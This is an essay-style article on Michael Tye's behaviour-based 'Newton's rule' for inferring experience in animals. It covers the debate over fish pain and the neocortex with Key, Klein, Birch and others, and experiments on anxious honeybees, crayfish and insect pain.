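# Michael Tye on whether fish, insects and crabs have experiences

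## How Tye infers experience from behaviour

Michael Tye (born 1950) is a British philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work on consciousness. In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016) and related papers, he argues that it is rational to prefer the view that fish and hermit crabs feel pain and that honeybees can be anxious, though he doubts that insects in general feel pain.

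Few people deny that dogs and apes have experiences, but experts disagree about fish and insects. A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with roughly 100 billion in a human, and a very different kind of nervous system. Birch (2020) points out in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that researchers don't agree on whether any invertebrate is conscious or on a method that could settle the question. Some hold that insects are natural zombies, which behave cleverly but feel nothing. Tye proposes a method and uses it to reach his verdicts on particular animals.

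### Pain and nociception

A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, which are states there is something it is like to be in, such as pain, an itch or seeing red. In an interview with Oppenheimer (2026), *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?*, Tye distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from other things called consciousness, such as being awake, knowing that one is late for an appointment, or being aware of one's own mental states. He uses "sentience" for phenomenal consciousness of any kind, so a creature that saw colours but never felt pleasure or pain would be sentient. Some writers use the word only for the capacity for pleasure and pain.

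The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage (quoted in Tomasik 2014). Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of damaging stimuli, and it can occur without any feeling, as it does in a patient under general anaesthetic. An animal that jerks away from a hot surface shows nociception but does not necessarily feel pain. Tye holds that pain is by its nature felt, so if a crab is in pain, it is consciously in pain.

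### Newton's rule

Tye takes his principle of inference from Isaac Newton and calls it Newton's rule. The philosopher Colin Klein, himself a defender of insect experience, gives the wording in his review of *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*: when effects in nature are alike, the causes we give for them "must be, as far as possible, the same". Applied to animals, the argument runs:

1. In humans, a certain feeling causes a characteristic pattern of behaviour.
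2. An animal shows the same pattern, or a very similar one, in response to the same kind of stimulus.
3. We know of no defeater, that is, no reason to believe that the animal's behaviour has a cause that cannot be squared with the feeling.
4. So it is rational to prefer the view that the animal has the feeling to the view that it lacks it.

Besides pulling her leg away, a person who injures her ankle guards it for days and learns to avoid whatever hurt it. She will also put up with the pain if she is doing something she values enough, which researchers call a motivational trade-off. Tye told Oppenheimer that the pain produces all this behaviour through other mental states: she wants the pain to stop, believes its source is in a certain place, and decides to move elsewhere. If an animal guards its wounds, learns from them and makes trade-offs, and nothing we know about it points to a different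 cause, we should favour the view that it too is in pain.

Some animals' behaviour does not support an inference to experience. Tye estimates that a leech, for example, has about 400 neurons in each segment of its body. Receptors for vibration and scent turn it automatically towards its prey, and he compares it to a door that opens when someone stands in front of it. Its movements show no sign of desires or decisions, so a feeling is not needed to explain them.

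To show what a defeater is, Tye (2016), in *Are insects sentient?*, imagines an autopsy that finds no brain in someone who had behaved all their life like everybody else. We would conclude that the person had been a kind of android, controlled by others from outside, and had never felt anything. The discovery defeats the inference from behaviour to experience because it points to another cause for the same behaviour. A mere difference between the animal and us does not do that. A hermit crab has far fewer neurons than a human being, but it still behaves as a creature in pain does, and Tye asks why having fewer neurons should change the cause of that behaviour. The most disputed candidate for a defeater is the absence, in fish, of a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain.

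### Evidence without a theory

Newton's rule is a principle of evidence, so someone can use it without a view on what consciousness is. Tye wanted this independence because nobody has a definition of consciousness in objective terms and no empirical theory of it is generally accepted, according to *A conversation with Professor Michael Tye, August 24, 2016* (2016), the notes of his talk with the funder Open Philanthropy. A verdict on crabs that rested on one theory would persuade only people who already accepted that theory. Tye's argument doesn't use his own well-known theory, on which what an experience is like depends on what it represents.

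He defends the principle by considering how we know that other people have minds. In his own summary of the book, Tye argues that we credit friends and neighbours with experiences because doing so best explains how they behave. He rejects the views that we generalise from our own case or literally perceive the minds of others. He thinks that the same reasoning from behaviour applies to animals. Klein notes that Tye needs a weak functionalism, on which the same experiences, other things being equal, cause the same sorts of adaptive behaviour. Someone who thinks that feelings have no effects on behaviour therefore could not use the argument.

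Tye's conclusion is modest. He told Oppenheimer that our confidence that an animal feels pain may be too low to justify believing it outright but high enough to make it rational to favour that view over its denial. Someone who put the chance at 60 per cent would be in that position. Tye applied the same standard to machines in *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?* (2024), where he says in the abstract that he is offering "rational preference" rather than certainty.

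### Uncertain evidence and borderline consciousness

Tye does not take weak evidence about an animal to mean that the animal is only partly conscious. In his 2022 review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, David Papineau illustrates the distinction with an earthworm, which moves about purposefully on a rudimentary nervous system. It is hard to say whether the worm is conscious, either because there is a definite answer that we don't know or because there is no definite answer.

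Tye has changed his mind about whether there can be ambiguous cases of consciousness. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, his theory in 2016 was likely to allow for them. By 2021, in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he held that we cannot conceive of one. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a summary that Tye checked in 2025, gives his examples. A patient in the dentist's chair may be unsure whether a sensation is pain or pressure, but she certainly feels something. A listener straining to hear a faint tone either hears it or hears silence, and hearing silence is also an experience. In both cases the person is clearly having an experience, even if it is unclear what the experience is.

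Tye's considered position, which he gives in a comment on a blog post by Schwitzgebel (2021), *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, is that there are borderline cases of consciousness in a sense, but only with respect to what one is conscious of. He thinks there is also an underlying element, which he calls consciousness*, that is either present or absent, with nothing in between. Every physical feature of a complex system such as a brain comes in degrees, so he concludes that the fundamental constituents of matter must already have consciousness* and pass it on to certain states of complex creatures.

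That is a lot to accept for a claim that rests on what we can imagine. Papineau observes that many people in the nineteenth century would have ruled out borderline cases of life, because they thought a vital force was either present or absent; we now accept viruses as borderline. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, in their review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, add that the condition under which consciousness* passes to a whole creature is itself vague, so there seems to be no sharp boundary when the question is about whole animals. In *Borderline Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there are cases in which experience is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. If he is right, there may be simple animals for which neither "it feels something" nor "it feels nothing" is definitely true, and then there would be no correct answer for a rational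 preference between the two to match. Newton's rule does not depend on how this dispute ends, since Tye proposed it while he still allowed for ambiguous cases.

### Klein's objections

Klein is sympathetic to Tye's conclusions but uneasy about how he reaches them. He asks us to picture Adam, who is writhing on the ground and clutching his ankle. Nobody objects when we infer that Adam is in pain. But Adam is human, and we have many other reasons to think that he can have experiences, so we need the writhing only to work out which one he is having. We lack that background with a crab, so one piece of behaviour has to support both the claim that the crab feels anything at all and the claim that it feels pain. Tye's definitions make this gap easy to miss. He holds that a creature is conscious if and only if it has experiences, so evidence for any single experience is also evidence for consciousness.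 The case for an animal can therefore build up piece by piece, with no prior argument that it is the kind of thing that feels.

Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 20 that crabs feel anything, and that a certain behaviour is four times as likely in a crab that feels pain as in one that feels nothing. The odds rise to 1 to 5, so the sceptic should still think that crabs probably don't feel pain. Newton's rule supports preferring the view that they do only for someone who began without strong doubts, or who has enough separate kinds of behaviour to overcome them. The sceptic needs a good reason for starting with such low odds. The usual reason is that crabs lack a neocortex, and Klein finds Tye's evidence against this reason reasonably persuasive.

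Klein is also unsure whether a defeater returns us to having no opinion or gives us positive reason to think that the animal feels nothing. The autopsy suggests the second, because the missing brain reveals a rival cause of the behaviour. But if an animal lacks a brain region whose role is in dispute, that would seem only to remove the support that its behaviour had given. Klein also wonders why, if new information simply moves our confidence up or down, Tye starts from a default that stands until someone challenges it.

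Birch makes a stronger version of the same objection. Experimenters have found learned avoidance of harmful stimuli in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, and in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. Humans often avoid things because of unpleasant experiences, so applying "same effect, same cause" uncritically would imply that a severed spinal cord has such experiences too. Birch argues that to avoid this conclusion, Tye has to say what a system needs to be conscious, which requires the kind of theory Tye hoped to do without.

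Tye's partial answer is that learned avoidance is one part of pain behaviour, and that the worm is unlikely to be conscious because its behaviour is inflexible. The difficulty then is how much of the human pattern an animal must show. Tye believes we can describe behaviour neutrally enough to compare animals with very different bodies. Klein is not so sure, and notes that morphine may quiet an animal by sedating it rather than by relieving pain. Tye excludes plants because he thinks they are too simple for flexible behaviour. Klein replies that people have said the same of insects, and in 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported something like associative learning in plants. Klein doubts that plants are conscious, but he objects that without some background theory, Tye has little to say to someone who thinks they are.

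### Behaviour without awareness

A different objection comes from human psychology. People can process information in complex ways without being conscious of it. Perhaps all complex processing in bees and crabs is unconscious too, in which case their behaviour would not be evidence that they have experiences.

Tye accepts the fact but disputes the inference. In masking experiments, psychologists flash a stimulus and follow it with another that keeps the first out of awareness. The brain may still process the masked stimulus deeply enough to affect what the person does next. With slightly different timing or intensity, the person sees the stimulus and immediately behaves very differently. Tye says the obvious explanation is that consciousness makes the difference. He therefore asks whether bees and crabs act like people who have missed the stimulus or like people who have seen it, and he thinks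 they act like those who have seen it. He adds that people who process some things unconsciously are conscious of others, so unconscious cognition in an animal would not be a sign that it lacks experiences altogether.

Some of the experiments that Birch reviews add detail to this reply. Travers, Frith and Shea (2018) showed people arrowheads just before a target appeared on one side of a screen. The arrowheads primed a response in the direction they pointed, even when they were masked so that people didn't see them. When the experimenters reversed the relation between arrows and target, only the people who had seen the arrowheads adapted within a hundred trials. Clark and Squire found that people learn to link a tone with a puff of air to the eye one second later only if they notice the connection. So awareness does seem to help with some abilities, though psychologists still argue over to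 what extent simpler conditioning needs it too.

These results support a more demanding test than the one Tye applies. Birch wants researchers to find a cluster of such abilities in an animal and then show that masking switches them off together, as it seems to in humans. One ability alone proves little, because a critic can always say that the animal manages it unconsciously. Browning and Veit, in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, question even this test, because indicators drawn from the contrast between conscious and unconscious processing in humans may not be valid for telling conscious creatures from creatures that are never conscious. The experiments on arrowheads and tones also do not compare felt with unfelt pain, although most of Tye's verdicts concern pain.

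### Morgan's canon and simplicity

Klein thinks the book's biggest flaw is that Tye does not discuss Morgan's canon, and the reviewer for The Philosophers' Magazine also complains of the omission. In the 1890s C. Lloyd Morgan, a pioneer of the study of animal behaviour, held that nobody should interpret what an animal does in terms of higher psychological processes if lower ones can fairly account for it. Many students of animal behaviour still follow this rule, partly to protect themselves from reading human feelings into animals. Under the canon, we assume an animal is not conscious until we find good reason to think it is. Newton's rule is close to the opposite, because it has us assume consciousness once the behaviour matches, until we find good reason against it. Klein dislikes the canon, which he thinks has held the field back, but he considers it an open question whether Newton's rule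 can protect researchers equally well.

When Oppenheimer objected that the burden of proof lies on those who make the surprising claim, Tye appealed to Occam's razor. If we keep meeting the same effect, he argued, we have no reason to bring in a new cause when the old one will do. Many readers take Morgan's canon to be an appeal to simplicity as well, which would leave two simplicity arguments with opposing conclusions. Morgan himself did not take it that way. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, a study of the principle's history, quotes him anticipating the objection that it may shut our eyes to the simplest explanation. Cartmill (2000) goes further in *Animal Consciousness*, arguing that the canon is the more economical option only if conscious events have no effect on human behaviour. Once we grant that pain makes people guard their wounds, explaining the same behaviour in a fish without appealing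 to pain means adding a second kind of cause.

This favours Tye if the canon is a rule of economy, but less so if it is a safeguard. On that alternative reading, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers must show that basic mechanisms cannot produce a behaviour before they credit an animal with anything more humanlike. Even as a rule of economy, the canon does not always favour Tye. When reflexes or learning without awareness are enough to produce an animal's behaviour, a sceptic can explain it without adding a new kind of cause, because humans have these processes too. A rat's spinal cord, for example, can learn to avoid a shock when disconnected from the brain. Simplicity therefore supports Tye's inference only for behaviour that, in humans, depends on the feeling itself.

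## Fish pain and the argument from the missing neocortex

Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, made the fullest case for treating the missing neocortex as a defeater in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016). It was a target article in *Animal Sentience*, which publishes short commentaries alongside its main papers, and it drew more than forty responses, most of them critical. The journal's list of responses includes none by Tye, but he answers arguments of this kind in *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, published in November 2016.

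### Key's argument

Key's argument runs as follows:

1. The structure of a neural circuit determines what it can do, and across the vertebrates the same basic functions depend on the same structures.
2. In humans, the feeling of pain depends on identifiable regions of the cortex, which have a particular arrangement of cells, local circuits and long-range connections.
3. A vertebrate without these features cannot feel pain.
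4. Fish do not have them.
5. So fish do not feel pain.

Key supports the link between structure and function with examples that hold from fish to humans. Smell depends on clusters of nerve endings in the olfactory bulbs, and swimming and walking depend on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. There is also good evidence that the cortex matters to human pain. In *Fish and Microchips*, the philosopher Matthias Michel cites work showing that activity in the insula, a fold of the cortex, rises and falls with how intense a pain feels. He also cites lesion studies suggesting that people need parts of the somatosensory cortex, which processes signals from the body, to feel pain.

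Many critics took Key to mean that only an animal with a human-like cortex can feel pain. In *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) replied that he had never claimed this. He said he had used the human brain to find out what kind of circuitry pain requires, and that any vertebrate with that circuitry might feel pain, whether or not anatomists would call the tissue a cortex. He regards the circuitry as necessary for pain but not sufficient. On his account, it matters because it allows the brain to combine information from many regions and to amplify some signals over others.

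### The experiments on fish

Tye's case for fish rests on their behaviour. In the best-known experiment, published in 2003, Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle injected the lips of some rainbow trout with bee venom or acetic acid, and the lips of others with salt water. The trout given venom or acid rocked from side to side, and some rubbed their lips on the gravel. They took nearly three hours to start feeding again, about twice as long as those given salt water. Sneddon then found that morphine reduced such reactions. Tye apparently valued her work, since the notes of his 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy list her among the people to consult next.

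Michel describes other results that resemble the human pattern. Fish learn to flee at a signal that comes before a harmful stimulus, and carp may avoid a place for months after being hooked there. Sneddon also reported that fish injected with a harmful chemical will leave a tank with objects in it for a bare one, provided the water in the bare tank contains a powerful painkiller. This finding matters most for Tye because the fish give up surroundings they would otherwise prefer to get relief. Such a motivational trade-off is much harder to explain as a reflex than darting away from a shock.

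Key does not trust behavioural tests like these. In an earlier paper, *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2014) pointed out that people with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus they cannot feel. Goldfish still flee from electric shocks after their forebrains are removed, and many forebrainless fish still learn to avoid shocks, though more slowly. Rats injected with formalin in the paw shake and lick it, and they still do so after the forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem. This last result is awkward for Tye, because licking an injured paw is very like rubbing an injured lip. If a rat can lick its paw without the part of the brain that produces pain in mammals, the trout's rubbing is weak evidence that the trout feels anything.

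Key thinks the effects of painkillers do not settle the matter either. Morphine can act in the spinal cord and brainstem as well as the forebrain, so it may block a damage signal before it could become a feeling. But the formalin experiments also give Tye some support, because morphine calmed the intact rats but not those with disconnected forebrains. This suggests that in rats the drug affects this behaviour through the forebrain. Key says nobody knows where it works in fish. Experimenters could find out more by removing the forebrains of trout and seeing whether morphine still reduces the rubbing. If it no longer did, the drug would have to be doing more than blocking a signal in the spinal cord.

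Key also objects that fish do not look after their injuries. Fish that have lost part or all of the tail fin still swim continuously against a current, and fish whose fins are rotting from disease eat and swim like healthy ones. Guarding a wound is part of the pattern that Tye looks for, so its absence here is evidence against Tye's view. But this evidence is weaker than Key suggests, because a fish that stops swimming may starve or be eaten, and the trout in Sneddon's experiment did stop feeding for a while.

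James Rose, a zoologist at the University of Wyoming, thinks Key could have made much more of this. In *A critique of the paper*, Rose had already dismissed the 2003 trout experiment as flawed. In *Pain in fish* (2016), his commentary on Key, he adds that fish react remarkably little to surgery or to being hooked. He also points out that bony fish such as trout have very few C fibres, the most common damage-detecting fibres in mammals, which give rise to slow, burning, aching pain. These fish rely instead on faster A-delta fibres, which in humans produce a brief sting. The shortage of C fibres may matter less than Rose thinks, since the A-delta fibres of fish respond to the same kinds of stimulus as mammalian C fibres.

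Rose's best evidence concerns sharks and rays. They have no nociceptors, yet they swim away when an angler hooks them, and some even jump. We know that the usual cause of this behaviour is missing, which is a clear defeater, and Michel accepts it. Fleeing from a hook is therefore poor evidence of pain in any fish. But trout do have nociceptors, so the defeater does not apply to them, and the shark evidence does not explain why an injured fish would move to a bare tank to get a painkiller.

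Rose also disagrees with Key about reflexes. Key tends to class fish behaviour as reflexive, whereas Rose points out that humans do many complex things unconsciously that are not reflexes. Rose's position is easier for a sceptic to defend, because showing that an injured fish behaves flexibly refutes the claim that it is acting by reflex but does not by itself show that the fish feels anything.

### Tye's answer on the neocortex

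Tye devotes a chapter to differences between brains. In his own summary, he argues that when an animal's behaviour has a different neural explanation from ours, the difference does not in itself undercut the ordinary psychological explanation. We can say that a dog limps because its paw hurts without first checking that its brain produces the limp as ours would. Tye allows that some facts about the brain can defeat such an explanation, as in his example of the person with an empty skull. The sceptic therefore has to show that lacking a neocortex leaves an animal without feeling.

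Tye's main evidence that experience does not require a neocortex comes from children born with almost no cortex. The Philosophers' Magazine singles out his description of how these children interact with their caregivers. If they have experiences, a neocortex is not necessary for experience even in humans, and its absence in fish would do little to show that fish lack experiences. Klein finds this evidence largely persuasive but accepts that it is controversial.

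Michel explains why. Most children with the condition, hydranencephaly, die before birth or within weeks, or are in a vegetative state. A few respond to sounds, fix their eyes on objects and follow them. The amount of cortex that remains varies widely, and nobody has measured it precisely in the children who respond most. Some of what they do can happen without awareness. Monkeys that have lost the visual cortex can still move their eyes to a target, and so can people with blindsight, who do not consciously see it. Michel adds that a sceptic can treat the missing cortex as a reason not to infer experience from the children's behaviour, just as with fish.

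This last point shows how much Tye's argument depends on our attitude to the children. Most of us would struggle to believe that a child who responds to her mother feels nothing, and we would be right to give her pain relief. But we may be confident that other people have experiences partly because we know their brains are like ours, which is not true of these children. Their behaviour is some evidence that experience does not require a neocortex, but it is not an independent test of Tye's method, because we have to use the same inference from behaviour to decide that the children are conscious.

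Tye also uses evidence from birds to strengthen the conclusion about fish. Birds have no layered mammalian neocortex, yet few people think that a parrot or a crow feels nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness*, if conscious experience required a neocortex, it would have to be a distinctively mammalian adaptation.

Birds are a counterexample to the claim that an animal must have a neocortex to feel pain, but not to Key's view, since he argued in 2014 that birds have the necessary circuitry even though they lack a cortex. In his reply to the commentaries, he cites recordings from the part of the bird brain that processes sound. Its circuits handle information in stages, much as the mammalian auditory cortex does, and in songbirds, as in mice and primates, the motor regions send signals to the auditory region when the animal vocalises.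 Key admits that none of this shows that songbirds are aware of their songs. But the similarity allows him to accept that birds feel pain and still deny that fish do, so Tye needs a reason to think that the circuits birds share with mammals are also unnecessary for pain.

### The commentaries on Key

Several commentators denied that human pain depends on the cortex in the way Key's argument requires. Shriver grants that certain cortical regions play a direct part in pain at particular times, but it does not follow that a human could never feel pain without them. He thinks that studies of patients with brain damage, whose brains can reorganise, count against Key's reading. Damasio and Damasio likewise hold that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex. Shriver adds that nobody has identified a specific behaviour that the cortical pain regions make possible in mammals and that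 fish lack. This suits Tye's argument well, because if the cortex produces pain and pain affects what mammals do, a creature without a cortex should behave differently in some way that we can find.

Derbyshire (2016), who supports Key, concedes in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* that circuits below the cortex might give fish an immediate, raw "pain". He thinks the cortex is obviously necessary only for pain as an explicitly felt, subjective state, a kind of knowing. Tye, by contrast, holds that a creature can be in pain without being aware of its own mental states, so on his view the fish is in pain if the raw state feels like anything at all.

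A larger group of critics accept that humans need a cortex for pain but deny that fish do. Elwood compares pain with vision, which many vertebrates and invertebrates have despite completely different nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith and Seth also argue that pain may have a different neural basis in different animals. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Two unlike brains might both produce pain, just as a corkscrew with levers and a plain one both remove corks.

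Key answers that these critics suggest the brainstem or midbrain might do the work of the cortex, but none of them describes a circuit that could do it. Georg Striedter had argued that the same brain region may have different functions in different species, since fish can swim without the front part of the brain, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates. Key replied that similar circuits in the spinal cord produce the basic rhythm of movement in all vertebrates. Dogs and cats whose spinal cords have lost their connection to the brain can still make walking movements if a harness holds them up.

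Key is right that his critics offer no mechanism, though he has only part of one himself. He can say which circuits are active when people report pain, and that these circuits integrate and amplify signals, but he can't explain why this activity should hurt. If integration and amplification are what matter, we need to know whether a fish brain can do them by other means. In *Fish Feel*, Woodruff reviewed the anatomy and behaviour of bony fish and concluded that both are complex enough to support the hypothesis that fish are conscious.

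Inferring function from structure too confidently is also risky. The title of Segner (2016), *Why babies do not feel pain*, alludes to the time when surgeons withheld pain relief from babies because they believed babies could not feel pain. The philosopher Robert Jones objects that Key begs the question by assuming that pain requires the structures humans use. In later work, Deborah Brown and Key reply that their opponents also beg the question. They think it highly likely that different structures can realise the same mental state at some level of description, but they argue that nobody may assume this at every level. They propose asking which information-processing tasks pain requires and looking for these in fish. If we do not find them, they argue, that is evidence that fish feel no pain.

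### The burden of proof

Fish scientists still disagree about whether fish feel pain. *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, a 2025 review of painkillers, treats fish pain as established. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (2026) describes a growing body of solid evidence for it, but reports that its authors' views range from strong scepticism to full acceptance. Another 2026 review, *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)*, quotes the European Food Safety Authority's more guarded opinion that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable" of experiencing pain and fear. Brain imaging is unlikely to end the dispute soon because, as Rose (2014) and his co-authors observe, researchers can match a human brain scan with what the person reports feeling, but cannot do this with an animal.

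Key and Tye could agree about every experiment and still disagree about fish. Key argues that whoever asserts that fish feel pain bears the burden of proof, and he compares fish pain to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot in orbit, which nobody is obliged to disprove. He takes "fish do not feel pain" as the null hypothesis and dismisses several of his opponents' claims as just-so stories, including Broom's (2016) claim that active animals need some pain to survive. Most commentators disagreed with Key, who replied that popular opinion does not decide scientific questions. Merker, a neuroscientist who wrote three of the commentaries, retorted that talk of teapots and just-so stories would not make the substantive criticisms disappear.

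Tye follows Newton's rule and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a different cause for the same behaviour. The teapot is a poor comparison for his view because the teapot explains nothing we observe, whereas Tye uses pain to explain what fish do. But Key is not inventing a new cause either, and unconscious responses seem to be enough to explain fleeing and simple avoidance. Tye's case is stronger for the fish that accept a worse tank to get a painkiller, since none of Key's examples of animals without forebrains shows similar behaviour.

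Seth argues from precaution that where doubt remains, we should allow for the possibility that fish suffer. Since billions of fish are at stake, as Brown (2016) notes in *Fish pain*, this is a good reason to treat them more carefully. But it does not make it more likely that they feel pain, which is what Tye's argument is about.

Michel doubts that either side can win. He grants Tye's rule for the sake of argument, then describes an experiment in which nineteenth-century physiologists put a drop of acid on the thigh of a decapitated frog. The frog wiped the spot with the foot on that side. When they cut off that foot and applied the acid again, the frog tried with the stump, seemed to hesitate, and then used its other foot. If pain can arise in nervous systems very unlike ours, it is unclear why it could not arise in a frog's spinal cord. Tye would presumably answer that the missing brain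 is a defeater, but he would then have to explain why a missing neocortex is not. Michel argues that we cannot test any such dividing line without already knowing which creatures are conscious. He concludes that we should be agnostic about fish unless we discover that they meet some sufficient condition for consciousness.

Michel allows that defining pain by what it does in the mind would be one way out, and he mentions an account that Tye developed with Brian Cutter as a promising attempt. But Tye keeps his own theories out of the argument about animals, which weakens his case here because his only grounds for discounting the neocortex are then the children and, to a lesser extent, the birds. Someone who believes that those children feel something has good reason to favour the view that trout feel pain too, but it is possible to doubt this, accept Newton's rule and still side with Key.

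## Bees, other insects and hermit crabs

Insects and crabs are harder cases than fish because they do not share even the basic plan of the vertebrate brain. In 2016 Colin Klein, who reviewed Tye's book, and the neuroscientist Andrew Barron nevertheless used evidence about insect brains to argue that insects have experiences. Their target article, *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, appeared in *Animal Sentience*. Tye had a good deal of sympathy with it, but he explained in a short commentary why he would rather start with behaviour.

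### Insect brains and the vertebrate midbrain

Klein and Barron claim that certain activity in the midbrain, a region below the cortex, is enough for experience in humans and other vertebrates, and that insect brains work in the same way in every respect that matters to experience. They conclude that insects probably have experiences. The claim about humans comes from Merker. On his theory, the midbrain combines information from the senses, the state of the body and the animal's own movements into one model of the animal in its surroundings. An animal that moves under its own control needs such a model to choose what to do next.

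In *Insect consciousness* (2016), their reply to nineteen commentaries, Klein and Barron note that people can lose much of their cortex and still have experiences, though often different ones, whereas damage below the cortex is far more likely to stop experience altogether. The philosopher Christopher Hill objects in *Insects* (2016) that this evidence shows only that humans need the midbrain. Humans also need a heartbeat to be conscious, but nobody thinks the heart produces experience. To show that the midbrain is enough, Klein and Barron need examples of people who are conscious without a cortex. The children born with almost no cortex might be such people, but Hill finds their behaviour too primitive to be good evidence.

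Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, rejects the starting point, saying that no plausible theory places experience in the midbrain. He would look instead for circuits that monitor how the brain processes what it senses. Klein and Barron reply that insects have circuits that summarise sensory information and others that feed back to earlier stages of processing, but they doubt that this would satisfy him.

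Tye thinks this kind of dispute is inevitable when an argument rests on one theory of consciousness. Someone who doubts Merker's theory can grant that midbrain activity accompanies experience in humans and still deny that similar activity accompanies experience in insects. Tye still makes some use of the similarities between insect and mammalian brains. He takes them to show that his argument from behaviour has no immediate defeater, so they remove an objection to it but do not have to prove that insects feel anything.

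Tye also considers tests of metacognition, an animal's grasp of its own mental states. In one such test, an animal might recognise that an object's apparent colour differs from its real colour, and earn a reward by matching the apparent colour to the real colour of another object. The animal would have to know how the first object appears to it, so the object must appear to it in some way, which is an experience. Tye thinks these tests are worth running, but an animal that fails them may still be sentient, just as a one-year-old child can feel pain without being able to think of its state as painful.

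Klein and Barron agree about infants but are more cautious than Tye about what success would show. Barron and Clint Perry had trained honeybees to choose between two visual patterns, with sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The bees could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart, and did better overall as a result. A bee might leave because it registers its own uncertainty, or by default whenever neither pattern attracts it more than the other. Klein and Barron conclude that behaviour alone will never distinguish animals that have experiences from those that don't, and that researchers also need to know how the brain produces the behaviour.

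They are right that we could learn which explanation is correct by looking inside the bee. But we could tell from the mechanism whether the bee feels uncertain only if we already knew which mechanisms go with feeling, and Tye thinks their method can't solve this problem.

Hill's other objection is more of a problem for Tye. Klein and Barron note that bees assess objects according to their needs, draw on memory, make decisions and pursue goals they cannot currently perceive. Hill accepts that this resembles what conscious people do, but only loosely, and he doubts that insects can do the complex planning and decision-making that experience supports in us. Tye therefore needs a more specific match between insects and humans, and he thinks one experiment on honeybees provides it.

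### Anxious honeybees

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues tested whether honeybees do the same. They trained bees on two blends of the same pair of odours, one in a ratio of nine to one and the other with the ratio reversed. Sugar followed one blend and quinine followed the other, and the bees learned to extend their mouthparts only for the blend followed by sugar. The experimenters then shook some of the bees hard for a minute, to imitate a predator's attack on the nest, and offered all of them blends with intermediate ratios. The shaken bees were more likely to treat an ambiguous blend as a sign of quinine. They also had less dopamine, serotonin and octopamine in their blood.

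According to Tye, Bateson and her co-authors credit the bees only with something "functionally like" anxiety. He sees "no reason for their caution". If anxiety causes this pessimism in people, and a similar threat causes similar pessimism in bees, then by Newton's rule we should infer the same cause unless we know of a relevant difference.

Tye is right that anyone who accepts the rule needs a reason for saying only that bees have a state "functionally like" anxiety. One possible reason is that a simple change in an animal's threshold for responding could make it treat doubtful signals as bad ones for a while, without any feeling. This would be useful to any animal that has just survived an attack. Pessimism is also only one part of human anxiety, and Tye's case for anxiety in bees depends heavily on it, whereas his case for pain in fish draws on several kinds of behaviour.

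Later experiments have added to the evidence for emotion-like states in bees and their relatives. In 2016 Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka reported that bumblebees given an unexpected drop of sugar solution were quicker to approach an ambiguous signal, and that a drug that blocks dopamine removed the effect. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence from crayfish, along with other work on crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Crayfish stressed by electric fields avoided the brightly lit arms of a maze, and injections of serotonin had a similar effect on unstressed crayfish. Chlordiazepoxide, which relieves anxiety in people, made the stressed crayfish willing to explore the lit arms again. This similarity between the drug's effects in people and crayfish supports Tye's inference better than the anxious behaviour does by itself, and Bateson's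 experiment had no such test.

### Pain in other insects

Tye complains that Klein and Barron do not say which insects have which experiences. In 2016 he thought that insects in general probably do not feel pain, or at least that there is reason to doubt that they do. He relied on a 1984 review by C. H. Eisemann and colleagues, who reported that insects do not protect injured parts of their bodies and go on feeding and mating with severe abdominal wounds. Tsetse flies feed even when half-dissected, and locusts have kept eating while mantises ate them. A mammal in that condition would be in agony and behave accordingly. Because injured insects behave so differently from injured mammals, Newton's rule gives Tye no reason to infer that they feel pain.

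Klein and Barron replied that it is "obvious" that insects feel pain in a basic sense. By this they mean a sensation that goes with protecting the body from injury, and they group it with hunger, thirst and other sensations that keep an animal alive. They argue that nobody seriously doubts that an animal can feel hungry if it is conscious at all, and that pain should be no different. They also say that Eisemann's picture of insect behaviour as largely pre-programmed is outdated.

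Klein and Barron define pain as the sensation that makes animals protect their bodies. Even on that definition, a locust's failure to protect itself while a mantis eats it is evidence that it does not feel pain. Their comparison with hunger is more persuasive for bees. Tye already thinks that honeybees can be anxious, so he cannot doubt that they feel pain merely because they may feel nothing at all.

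The evidence on bees has also changed since 2016. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Chittka and colleagues let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C. The bees tended to avoid the heated feeders when all the feeders held equally strong sugar solution, but used them more when the unheated feeders held a weaker solution. They had learned to recognise the feeders by colour, so they were relying on memory and not just reacting to the heat. In a 2024 study, Gibbons and colleagues touched one antenna of each bee with a probe heated to 65°C. Over the next two minutes the bees groomed that antenna more than the other, and more than bees did after a touch from an unheated probe.

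The grooming contradicts the claim that insects never attend to an injured part, though it lasted only two minutes, far less than the days a person might spend guarding an injured ankle. The feeder experiment shows a motivational trade-off, which Tye counts as an important part of pain behaviour. He seems to have moved in this direction, since he told Oppenheimer in 2026 that some insects arguably show pain-like behaviour.

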